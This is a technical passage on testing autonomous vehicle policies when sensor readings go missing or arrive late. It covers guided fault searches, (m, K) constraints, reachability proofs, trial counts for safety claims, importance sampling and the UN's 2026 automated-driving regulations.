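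The reward needs careful scaling. Suppose readings go missing independently at a rate of 5%, and the fixed reward for a failure is zero. In the pedestrian example, a run without any losses has a total log-probability of −10.3 and leaves 15.9 metres to spare, so it scores −26.2. A run with only the eleven fatal losses scores −42.6, so the program would learn not to drop any readings. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) prevents this with a large additional penalty for runs without a failure. The penalty is 100,000 in its example of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, where the program controls the pedestrian and the sensor noise. The likelihood then matters only for choosing between failures. Stanford AI Lab describes this as the ideal, but notes that a weighted sum of danger and likelihood may be easier to optimise.

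The fault model also determines which fault patterns the program searches for. In the two-state model with a 5% drop rate and a mean outage of 20 steps, starting an outage lowers the log-probability by 5.9, each further missing step by only 0.05, and recovery by 3.0. One long outage is therefore much more likely than two short ones. With independent losses, every missing reading lowers the log-probability by 3.0, so the program searches for patterns that do damage with as few losses as possible.

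The effect of the next lost reading depends on the policy's memory, which the search program may be unable to read. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by having the program choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the program can return to an earlier point by replaying them. Sitorus and colleagues instead give the search program a recurrent memory. Their program steers several ships towards one with a collision-avoidance system, so it tests difficult traffic rather than sensor faults. They report that the trained program worked in different encounters and could be used against another version of the collision-avoidance system.

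### What guided searches have found

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft come too close. In 100 simulated encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near-collisions. In some of these, all three aircraft received instructions to climb at the same rate, so they converged horizontally without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this weakness, which suggests that the search can find real design problems. In another experiment with 100 two-aircraft encounters, guided search and random simulation had the same computing time. Guided search found more near-collisions the longer it ran, and random simulation found none.

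*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. Its deep reinforcement learning search found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by the tree search in the aircraft work, and it took less effort.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, searched for dangerous faults without considering their likelihood. They tested Baidu's Apollo driving system with a genetic algorithm, which starts from random fault settings, keeps the most harmful ones, and recombines and alters them. A setting scores highly if it brings the car closer to a collision or takes it further from its fault-free path. They also ran each scenario without the fault, and counted a safety violation only if the fault-free run was safe. Any fault search needs this check, because some scenarios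 end in a collision even with perfect sensors.

Most of their 24 types of camera and lidar fault degrade the data, for example through raindrops on a lens, rather than delaying or removing observations. In physical trials, they reproduced more than 60% of the violations the search had found. The others may be artefacts of the simulator, since a search for failures will also find those caused by modelling errors.

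A search that finds no failure is weak evidence of safety. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method can settle on a local optimum, such as one kind of near miss, and stop exploring. It also can't find failures caused by faults that the tester did not include. After 4,000 random runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability under that fault model is below about 0.075%. Guided runs don't give such a limit, because their faults are not a random sample from the fault model. A tester can check the search by running it on the single outages from the sweep and counting how many runs it needs to find one of the 55 known failures.

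Developers can also use a search program in training. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) argues that random faults may teach vehicles to handle minor faults but leave them vulnerable to critical ones. In the paper, the vehicles therefore train against a program that learns to choose disruptive errors. A policy trained this way needs a final test with a different search, just as a policy trained on one set of masks needs a test on others.

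### At most m missing readings in any K

Formal methods replace individual runs with a proof that covers every fault pattern within a stated limit. One common limit is that at most *m* of any *K* consecutive readings are missing. This is called a weakly hard constraint because a hard constraint allows no misses. *SAW* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2020) writes it as (m, K), but *REPOSE* (2026) uses the first number for the minimum number of successes. A limit of (2, 5) therefore allows two misses in *SAW* and three in *REPOSE*.

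Suppose a car travelling at 12 metres per second starts an emergency stop, and its software releases the brake whenever a reading is missing. Each step of braking lowers the car's speed by 0.8 metres per second, so with no missing readings it stops in 9.0 metres. Under a (2, 5) limit, the worst pattern repeats two missing readings followed by three present ones. At every step, this pattern has included as many missing readings as the limit allows up to that point, so no other permitted pattern leaves the car travelling faster.

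The car then misses two readings at each of the speeds 12, 9.6, 7.2, 4.8 and 2.4 metres per second, which sum to 36. Readings are a tenth of a second apart, so the misses add 0.2 × 36 = 7.2 metres, and the car needs 16.2 metres to stop. If the software holds the last command instead, only the misses before the first braking command affect the stopping distance.

| Limit | Stopping distance if missing readings release the brake | Stopping distance if the last command is held |
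|---|---|---|
| No misses | 9.0 m | 9.0 m |
| (1, 5) | 11.9 m | 10.2 m |
| (2, 5) | 16.2 m | 11.4 m |
| (4, 10) | 17.6 m | 13.8 m |

With an obstacle 15 metres away, the car is safe under all these limits if it holds the last command, but unsafe under (2, 5) if it releases the brake. The limit (4, 10) allows the same drop rate as (2, 5) but outages twice as long. Because the result depends so strongly on the response to a miss, *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) makes this response part of the constraint.

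In this example, the worst pattern is easy to work out because braking always helps. With most controllers it is harder to work out, and the tester has to compare patterns. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) tries every permitted pattern of a given length. Only 386 patterns of 10 steps have up to 4 misses.

To prove safety over unlimited time, Huang and colleagues divide the safe region into small boxes, for instance by position and speed. For each box, their tool computes where the system can be one step later, with and without a reading, and links the box to every box the system might reach. It then follows all sequences of *K* steps with at most *m* misses and removes any box from which the system could leave the safe region. Finally, it repeatedly removes boxes that lead to removed ones until no more can be removed. A system that starts in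 one of the remaining boxes stays safe indefinitely, provided the misses stay within the limit.

One of their examples resembles a cart that a controller pushes back to a mark. Dividing position and speed into 50 intervals each gives 2,500 boxes, and with a (2, 5) limit the tool proved 1,622 of them safe in 73 seconds. All six of their examples have only one or two variables, and the controllers are short formulas rather than neural networks. Six variables would need 50⁶ boxes, or about 16 billion. For a history-dependent policy, the state also includes past readings, so a window of 16 gap readings alone would add 16 variables.

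The proof also needs something to guarantee the limit. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) points out that weakly hard models ultimately rely on a scheduler, the software that allocates computing time, to enforce deadlines. A scheduler can enforce the limit when faults come from an overloaded computer, but not when they come from spray blocking a camera.

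### Enclosing every state the car can reach

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system can reach from a set of starting states. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that the exact set is intractable for nonlinear systems with neural controllers, so researchers compute a larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no collision, neither does the exact set. If it does contain one, the system may still be safe, because the collision may be in a state the system can't reach.

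The calculation in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in the current enclosure, moves the enclosure forward one control step with the command held constant, and repeats. Suppose a car is 28 to 30 metres from an obstacle, travelling at 14.8 to 15.2 metres per second, and the network's braking command for all such inputs is between 6 and 8 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second later, the car is 26.5 to 28.6 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 14.0 to 14.6 metres per second.

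To account for dropout, the tester also computes the result without a command. If a missing reading releases the brake, the speed stays between 14.8 and 15.2 metres per second, so the combined enclosure runs from 14.0 to 15.2. The tester can exclude patterns that the (m, K) limit forbids by keeping count of the misses, as Huang and colleagues do. For a delay of up to three steps, the network's input can come from any of the last four enclosures. In both cases, the enclosure grows faster than with perfect sensing, so the proof is more likely to fail for a safe car.

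These proofs rest on strong assumptions. *Closing the Loop* (2026) and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) both analyse systems with known equations of motion, bounded disturbances and a fixed number of steps. For example, a five-second proof for a car on a dry road doesn't cover longer braking distances on ice, a car ahead that stops faster than the assumed limit because it hits a lorry, or anything that happens after five seconds. *FABRIC* also assumes a fully connected network without memory, which excludes most history-dependent policies. In 2019, *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* left problems with more variables to future work, and system size is still a serious obstacle.

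Recent work covers parts of the problem of missing and late observations:

- *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) verifies neural controllers under time delay when the system's coefficients are known only within intervals. A guarantee that holds for any delay is out of reach for an unstable system such as the balanced pole.
- *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints* (2025) handles both delay and random data loss and gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. Its systems are linear and its controllers are not neural networks.

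No comparable result appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026 for neural controllers whose inputs go missing under an (m, K) limit. Sweeps and guided searches are therefore the practical methods for the policies described in the earlier sections, and formal proofs are more useful for a simple backup controller.

### How much an unlikely failure matters

Developers may object that the worst pattern is too unlikely to justify a change, and Lee and colleagues' results give this objection some support. They searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters for cases in which ACAS X failed but the older system did not. Among the 27,000 most promising paths, they found 28 near-collisions, all of which they judged rare in operation. When they searched for cases in which only the older system failed, they found 39. Preventing rare failures can also make ordinary operation worse. For example, if ACAS X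 intervened earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, it would issue more alerts in ordinary flight.

The opposing argument is that the estimated probability of a failure depends on the fault model. The invented log in the section on fault records, with about 1% of readings missing, shows how large this effect can be. The table gives the probability that the 11 readings after the pedestrian appears are all missing.

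| Fault model | Probability of losing those 11 readings |
|---|---|
| Independent losses | 1 in 10²² |
| Two-state model fitted to the log | 1 in 1,500 |
| Short and long outages modelled separately | 1 in 170 |

A developer who had looked at the outage lengths would give this failure priority rather than dismiss it by assuming that losses are independent. Even the last figure may be too low, because it is based on the assumption that outages are unrelated to pedestrians, and real outages can cluster in difficult driving.

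The fault model similarly affects how long an outage engineers should design for. *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* (2026) bounds the probability of at least one run of *h* consecutive losses by summing the probabilities over all possible start times. With independent losses at a rate of 5%, the bound for an hour of driving is 36,000 × 0.05ʰ, which falls below one in a million at nine steps, or 0.9 seconds. In the two-state model with the same drop rate and a mean outage of 20 steps, an outage must last about 36 seconds to be that rare.

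Search results and frequency data are therefore most useful together. The tester first searches for dangerous patterns without excluding any as too unlikely, then calculates the probability of each under every fault model that the records do not rule out. A pattern that is rare under all of them can wait. If the models disagree, the tester knows which data to collect, such as the lengths of outages in low sun near pedestrian crossings. (The next section explains how to weight failures by their frequency.)

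Frequency data also help to judge a remedy. If the car in the pedestrian example braked hard as soon as five readings in a row were missing, it would stop with about 10 metres to spare, however long the outage lasted. Based on the figures in the section on simulation, this rule would cause a needless emergency stop about once in 94 hours if losses were independent, but 73 times an hour in the two-state model. At that rate, the cars behind would be in more danger than the pedestrian.

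## From test results to a claim about safety

The searches in the previous section can find harmful faults, but a safety claim has to combine the harm a fault can do with how often the fault happens.

### The accident rate as a sum

Let λ_i be the number of faults of type *i* per hour of driving, and h_i the probability that one such fault leads to harm. Faults then cause harmful events at a rate of

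R = λ₁h₁ + λ₂h₂ + λ₃h₃ + …

Each fault belongs to exactly one type, so a power failure that disables the radar and the camera together is its own type. Collisions that would happen even with perfect sensors do not count towards *h*.

Suppose a car has a two-second outage once every 100 hours of driving, and its developer wants these outages to cause at most 10⁻⁷ harmful events per hour of driving. For a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 500 hours a year, this limit equals one harmful event every two years. The probability of harm per outage can be at most 10⁻⁷/0.01 = 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000.

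The section on fault records used 3/*T* as the upper 95% limit on the rate of an event that has not occurred in *T* hours. Likewise, after *n* independent trials without a failure, the upper 95% limit on the probability of harm is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical trials, recommends this "rule of three" when no patient suffers a side effect. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure.

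At one minute each, the 300,000 trials take 5,000 hours, or about two days on 100 simulators running in real time. Waiting for the same number of outages in ordinary driving would take 30 million hours. Fault injection is 6,000 times faster because it skips the driving between outages.

A policy must be much safer than required to pass reliably. If its true probability of harm is 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the allowed limit, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. A plan that allows one failure requires about 474,000 trials, and this policy would pass it 92% of the time. The tester has to choose the plan before the first trial.

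Frequent mild faults are harder to show safe through testing than rare severe ones. At 10 readings a second, a 1% rate of single lost readings means 360 faults an hour. To show that these cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ harmful events an hour, the developer would need about 11 billion failure-free trials. It is more practical to prove that one lost reading delays braking by at most a tenth of a second and that the following distance allows for this delay.

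### What 95% confidence means

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% figure means that if the failure rate were above the limit, the chance of observing no failures would be at most 5%. It is not the probability that the car is safe. To calculate the probability that a system meets the limit, an assessor also needs a view of its safety from before the test.

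Few assessors can justify a complete set of prior beliefs, so Zhao and colleagues ask for only one. For example, an assessor may be 90% confident, from other evidence, that the probability of harm per outage is at most 10⁻⁶. Their method then finds the least favourable set of beliefs that is consistent with this statement. If no trial fails, the probability that harm per outage is below a limit *p* is at least approximately

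θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

where θ is the prior confidence that it is at most ε. With p = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 10⁻⁶, reaching a probability of 95% takes:

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

Strong prior evidence can make most of the trials unnecessary, but if an assessor assumes 90% prior confidence without evidence, the resulting pass is unjustified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that stops the vehicle without machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

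All these counts assume that the trials are independent. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that software failures are often correlated, and they cite earlier calculations where small departures from independence had a significant effect. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 recorded traffic scenarios and starts an outage at 300 different moments in each. If the scenario largely determines the outcome, the 300,000 trials provide little more information than 1,000 would. The limit on harm per outage is then close to 0.3%, which is 300 times too high.

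### When the outage rate is uncertain too

The calculation so far treats the rate of one outage per 100 hours as exact. But that rate is estimated from a log, and three outages in 300 hours are also consistent with a much higher rate.

The developer now relies on two upper limits, and either could be wrong. To keep the total chance of error within 5%, they can allow 2.5% for each. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* points out that the formula for zero events works at any confidence level. At 97.5% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 3.7.

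| Evidence for the outage rate | Upper limit on the rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 1.0 per 100 hours | 300,000 |
| 30 outages in 3,000 hours | 1.4 per 100 hours | 527,000 |
| 3 outages in 300 hours | 2.9 per 100 hours | 1,078,000 |

If the developer has only the 300-hour log and stops after 300,000 trials, the developer can support a limit of 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ harmful events an hour, not 10⁻⁷. Longer fault records can replace hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. However, even a long log gives the fault rate only for the vehicles, roads and seasons it covers.

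### Five premises

The step from simulated trials to a rate of harm on the road rests on five premises:

1. The fault model matches the faults in operation.
2. The simulator matches the vehicle.
3. The tested policy is the deployed one.
4. The scenarios appear in the test as often as they occur on the road.
5. The failure criterion captures harm.

Real outages may last longer than those in the fault model or cluster in difficult conditions, as the fault records show. The best way to check is with a log long enough to show how long outages last and how they relate to traffic and weather. Without one, a tester can assume faults worse than any that the sensor's specification allows. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, took this approach with the planning software of a self-driving lorry. They added noise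 to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, with a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road at a distance of 50 metres. They argue that the lorry should be at least as safe with a sensor that has smaller errors.

This argument has a gap because their noise model treats the errors at successive steps as independent. A sensor that always reads one metre too far has smaller errors than the model assumes, but under the model, the probability of ten errors in a row of at least one metre in that direction is only about 8 in a million. For dropout, the assumption that a harsher test covers a milder one can also be false. In the flickering-screen experiment, the ten-screen stack performed worse when more screens became visible. A tester who relies on a worst-case fault model should therefore test milder faults as well.

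A simulated car may brake better than the real one or receive cleaner readings after an outage. To check this, a tester can inject the same outages on a test track and compare stopping distances, minimum gaps and commands. But even if the simulator never wrongly predicts a safe outcome in 300 track tests, the upper limit on the rate of such errors is still 1%, a thousand times the permitted rate of harm of one in 100,000 outages. Track tests alone therefore cannot validate the simulator to the required level. The tester also has to check parts of the simulator separately, such as tyre grip, brake response and sensor timing, and show that the simulated car passes with a margin larger than the errors in those parts.

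Developers often update a policy after testing it, and they may convert the network to lower numerical precision so that it runs on the car's computer. They can confirm that the car has the tested system by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights and software, then replaying recorded inputs on the car's computer and checking that the commands match. If the policy has changed, the old trials are at best prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues consider the argument that a simple safety subsystem keeps the overall failure rate constant while the learned part changes. They accept it only as a first approximation, because a new policy also changes which failures the subsystem has to handle.

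*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) defines the probability of failure under a distribution of ordinary traffic. For sensor faults, the relevant distribution is the traffic when faults happen, which may be different. Suppose that heavy traffic makes up 5% of driving but contains half of the outages, and that the probability of harm per outage is 2 × 10⁻⁵ in heavy traffic and 10⁻⁶ elsewhere. If the tester starts outages at random moments of driving, the average is 0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.95 × 10⁻⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is about a fifth of the car's target. The true average is 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1.05 × 10⁻⁵, so the car misses the target. The tester therefore needs a record of what the vehicle was doing when each outage began.

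The criterion for passing a test may not measure harm well. A car can avoid a collision and still cause one behind it, and a bus can avoid one by braking so hard that a standing passenger falls. A vehicle can also break a rule for a good reason. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. Task scores are even less reliable measures of harm. In the drawer task, the success rate was 99.6%, but no episode stayed within the safety limit. A tester can compare the criterion with injury and insurance records and continue each run until following traffic has reacted. Counting near misses also helps. In 300 runs with noise chosen to cause trouble, Warner and colleagues found nine collisions and ten further cases in which the lorry came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

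### Importance sampling and its blind spots

When failures are rare, a tester can deliberately simulate dangerous faults more often and correct for this afterwards. This is importance sampling. The tester draws each fault pattern *x* from a distribution *q*, which favours dangerous patterns, instead of the fault model *p*. As Corso and colleagues describe, each failure then receives a weight, and the estimated probability of harm is

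ĥ = (1/N) · Σ p(x_j)/q(x_j), summed over the runs that end in harm

For example, the car in the previous section hits the pedestrian if it loses the first 11 readings after the pedestrian appears. At an independent drop rate of 20%, the probability of this is 0.2¹¹, or 1 in 49 million. The tester raises the drop rate for those 11 readings to 80%, so they all go missing in 8.6% of runs. The tester then weights each collision by (0.2/0.8)¹¹, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which brings the estimated probability back to 1 in 49 million. About 1,060 runs give a standard error of 10% of the estimate, compared with 4.9 billion runs at the normal drop rate.

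The reduction in runs depends on raising the drop rate only for readings that affect the outcome. If the tester also raises it for ten readings that don't, the weights vary so much that the same precision takes about 150 million runs.

A more dangerous mistake is to overlook a way of failing. Suppose the policy also releases the brake and hits the pedestrian if six particular readings go missing while it is braking. At a drop rate of 20%, the probability of this is 0.2⁶, or 1 in 15,600, about 3,000 times that of the failure the tester knows about. But if the tester leaves the drop rate for those six readings unchanged, there is a 93% chance that none of the 1,060 runs will contain the second failure. In that case, the tester reports a risk of 1 in 49 million with a standard error of 10%.

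Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that sampling can underestimate the probability of failure even in a one-dimensional problem. They consider a normally distributed disturbance that causes failure if it is too high or too low, and a sampler that concentrates on high values. The estimate settles near the probability of the high failures alone. Its measured error looks acceptable because the runs include no low failures.

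*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows the same effect on a problem with three failure regions. In the hardest version, an existing method tended to miss one of the regions. Its average estimate was 24% off, although 50 repeated estimates varied by only about 7%. The paper's method was 8% off and varied by 15%, so the less accurate method looked more reliable. The paper's method starts with samples spread far from normal conditions, which makes it more likely to find distant failures.

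In work on the lorry, Warner and colleagues found no collisions in 2,000 random runs. They then trained two search methods for 1,000 runs each and evaluated each in 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in about 95% of the evaluation runs, and a method based on a diffusion model (a type of generative network) caused one in about 3%. Both methods chose the noise, so neither percentage is an accident rate. Adaptive stress testing was more efficient, but it tended to repeat one pattern of failure. The diffusion method found more varied and more probable failures, so it would be a better starting point for choosing *q*.

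Several precautions reduce the risk of a misleading estimate. The tester can add plain random runs, and about 47,000 of them would have a 95% chance of finding the missed braking failure in the example. The tester can also draw a tenth of all samples from the original fault model, which keeps every weight at or below 10 but does not guarantee that a rare failure will turn up. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes error bounds that hold for a limited number of samples. Such bounds can account for the largest possible weight. In the example, a braking failure with the first 11 readings all present would have a weight of 4¹¹, or about 4 million, which should be taken as a sign that the sampler is unsuitable.

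Arief and colleagues train a classifier to identify a set of disturbances that contains all the failures, then estimate the probability of that larger set. This gives an upper limit on the risk, but only if increasing a disturbance never turns a failure into a success. A history-dependent policy may violate this condition, because a longer outage can trigger a fallback that a shorter one does not.

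### A theorem about lost reward

A mathematical bound could make some of this testing unnecessary. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much reward a policy loses when a random process removes sensor channels. The theorem and the four-robot comparison come from the same paper, which was accepted to a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

At each step, the policy chooses its command from an incomplete observation. The proof compares the expected future reward of that command with that of the command the policy would have chosen from the full observation. If *C* is the largest possible difference at one step and γ is the discount factor, by which a reward loses value with each step of waiting, the total discounted loss is at most

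(average loss) + C·D

with high probability. The deviation factor *D* allows for unlucky sequences of faults:

D = √(2τ·ln(2/δ)/(1 − γ²)) + (4/3)·τ·ln(2/δ)

Here δ is the permitted chance of error, and τ is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the system's state barely depends on its starting condition. The average loss grows with the share of missing readings and with how strongly the policy reacts to each channel. This part of the theorem helps a designer see why a policy that depends heavily on one unreliable sensor is at risk.

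The deviation factor is less useful. The loss is at most *C* at each step, so the discounted total can't exceed *C*/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the discount factor in the paper's experiments, this trivial cap is 100·*C*. At 95% confidence and a mixing time of 10 steps, the two terms of *D* are 60.9 and 49.2, which add up to 110, so the theorem adds nothing to the trivial cap. *D* falls below 100 only for mixing times of about 8 steps or less. In the two-state model with a mean outage of 20 steps and a 5% drop rate, the correlation between the sensor's present and later status takes about 18 steps to fall to 37%, so outages of this length probably make the mixing time too long for the theorem to be useful.

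The theorem also covers only smooth policies, meaning those whose commands change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input. A neural network may satisfy this with a very large multiple. If a policy goes from no braking to braking at 8 metres per second squared when the gap shrinks by 10 centimetres, the multiple must be at least 80 metres per second squared for each metre, and *C* grows in proportion.

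The theorem also requires faults that are independent of the state. Low sun and dense traffic break this assumption, and a random fault can also break it if it lasts. After a second without readings, the car's position depends on the commands it issued during the outage, so the missing reading and the car's state are related.

In addition, the theorem applies to a policy that acts on the current observation. The transformer that did best in the experiments acts on a history of observations, so one lost reading can affect many later commands. One could apply the theorem to the transformer by treating the whole window as one long observation, but with 16 readings of equal range and influence, *C* would be up to 16 times as large.

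Even a tight bound on reward would not limit harm. At γ = 0.99 and 10 steps a second, a collision after one minute counts only 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or 0.2%, as much as an immediate one. A policy can also injure someone once in 1,000 outages while losing little reward on average. The theorem can help explain why some policies tolerate dropout better than others, but it cannot replace the 300,000 trials.

### Detection, redundancy and the time to stop

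Few vehicles would rely on the policy alone during a long outage. A detector notices the missing data, a second sensor may take over, and a fallback stops the car if necessary. All of these belong in the tested system, because each can prevent harm and each can cause it. If a detector misses a share *u* of the outages, the probability of harm per outage is

h = u·h_blind + (1 − u)·h_stop

where h_blind is the probability of harm if the car drives on unaware and h_stop is the probability of harm during the fallback. If h_blind is 1%, at most one outage in 1,000 can go undetected, even if stopping is perfectly safe. Showing this takes about 3,000 outages without a miss. They should include faults that leave no gap in the data, such as frozen images.

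Some detectors are part of the learned system. The driving agent in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (see the section on missing observations) rejects readings that differ too much from its internal model's predictions. A detector like this may also reject a correct reading of a rare event, such as a pedestrian stepping out. Hong (2026) reports in *The Boiling Frog Threshold* that agents with this kind of self-monitoring can miss periodic sensor errors entirely and can fail before they notice gradual errors.

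False alarms also add to the accident rate. If the detector stops the car needlessly once every 10 hours and each stop has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, false alarms alone cause 10⁻⁷ harmful events an hour, which is the entire target. Making the detector more sensitive lowers *u* but usually raises the number of false alarms, so the tester has to measure both at the same sensitivity setting.

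A second sensor helps much less if it shares causes of failure with the first. Suppose each has a two-second outage once every 100 hours. If the outages are independent, they overlap about once in 9 million hours. But if 1% of each sensor's outages come from a shared cable or computer and disable both, the sensors fail together once in 10,000 hours, about 900 times as often.

Even so, the second sensor greatly reduces the number of simulated trials needed. If double outages occur once in 10,000 hours, the permitted probability of harm per double outage is 10⁻³, which can be shown with 3,000 failure-free trials. But to show that double outages are this rare, the fault records must cover 30,000 hours of operation without one. The developer must also show that the car handles the far more frequent single outages with its remaining sensor.

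The car keeps moving while the fallback takes effect. At 25 metres per second, a car that takes half a second to detect an outage and then brakes gently at 3 metres per second squared travels 117 metres and stops after almost 9 seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared reduces this to 52 metres and 3.6 seconds, but makes a car behind more likely to hit it. If the fallback uses only the last readings before the outage, it has to remain safe for that whole time. Stopping in a traffic lane is still dangerous, so the test run should continue after the car stops.

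### What a failure proves and what a pass supports

One failed run proves that the tested system can fail under the simulated conditions. To show that the real vehicle has the same weakness, the tester needs to confirm only that the fault can occur and that the simulator reproduced this one run accurately. Repeating the run on a test track may confirm both, and the tester does not need to know how often the fault occurs.

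If the probability of harm per outage is exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁵, 300,000 trials produce three failures on average, so one failure does not prove that the accident rate is too high. Seven or more would be strong evidence that the true probability is above the limit, while one to six would be inconclusive. If the developer changes the policy to remove the weakness, the count restarts at zero, but the failed scenario remains a useful check on every later version.

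If the five premises hold, passing a test supports an upper limit on the probability of harm from the faults it included. More failure-free runs lower that limit. With 100 such runs, a common number in research, the limit is 3% per outage. At one outage per 100 hours, this allows one harmful event about every 3,300 hours. Such a result is much better evidence for comparing policies than for deciding to drive without a human backup.

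After enough simulator runs, doubts about the premises matter more than the number of runs. Suppose an assessor sees a 10% chance that the simulator omits a hazard that would raise the probability of harm per outage to 10⁻³. This doubt alone adds 10⁻⁴ to the assessor's overall probability of harm per outage, which is ten times the permitted level. Another million runs of the same simulator would not reduce that figure, but track tests aimed at the suspected hazard could.

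## Approval of automated road vehicles

In the European Union, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer can sell a new type of car only after a government authority has examined it and granted type approval. For an automated car, the manufacturer has to convince the authority, among other things, that the car stays safe when observations go missing or arrive late. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without government approval, and the regulator can seek a recall if a vehicle turns out to be unsafe.

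### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States.

Both require a safety management system, an audited set of procedures for controlling hazards throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must also test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that the test environments are credible. It must then use the evidence to argue, in a safety case, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report on their performance. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless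 vehicles*, the cars must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Manufacturers therefore have to choose which outages and delays to test and defend their choice.

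Regulation No. 185 will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The United Nations (2026) sent them the draft on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month. The June vote was enough to establish the Global Technical Regulation, but each country still has to write it into national law. According to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, a country may adopt all or part of it, or state in writing why it can't.

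A guidance document will explain how to interpret both sets of rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists a version dated 13 November 2026, and the World Forum may adopt the document in March 2027 (*Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

### Failures, fallback and confirmatory tests

Paragraph 6.1.4.2 of Regulation No. 185 concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* interprets these words as any failure in the system's ability to drive under the conditions it was designed for, including internal faults and faults that come without a warning signal. On this reading, a frozen camera image and a dead camera are both failures.

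An amendment to the Global Technical Regulation, proposed two weeks before the vote, would require manufacturers to describe how the car responds to failures. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the possible responses as fallback, redundancy, different kinds of systems, or the removal of automated functions. A car that loses its front camera might stop, continue on radar, or keep driving without changing lanes. The amendment would also require manufacturers to document the limits of each simulation toolchain. For example, a simulator might be able to drop images but not deliver them in the wrong order.

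The drafts contain few numerical limits relevant to dropout. A May 2026 proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gives a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared in a table entry on fallback. At that rate, a car at 25 metres per second needs 78 metres and just over 6 seconds to stop.

The proposal also requires the car to record camera images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. This easily covers a 16-step window at 10 observations a second. But it may miss the cause of an error in a recurrent memory, because the slowest-fading memory described in the first section takes more than a minute to lose half of an error.

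The guidance may not specify how many fallback tests manufacturers need. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed removing references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that the revised text encourages manufacturers to explain which scenarios they chose and justify the overall number. A manufacturer could try to justify 20 runs or 20,000, so much depends on whether the assessor asks what failure rate the runs can rule out.

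Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer repeats the test if a car appears to fail. If the results match, the manufacturer develops a remedy and provides evidence for it. If they differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on next steps.

In this procedure, a repeat test can miss an occasional failure. If a car fails in 5% of runs with a two-second outage and the assessor finds one failure in 20 runs, the manufacturer still has a 36% chance of completing 20 runs with the same car without any failure. A clean repeat therefore doesn't cancel the original failure, and the two sides should pool their results. They should also compare exactly when each outage began.

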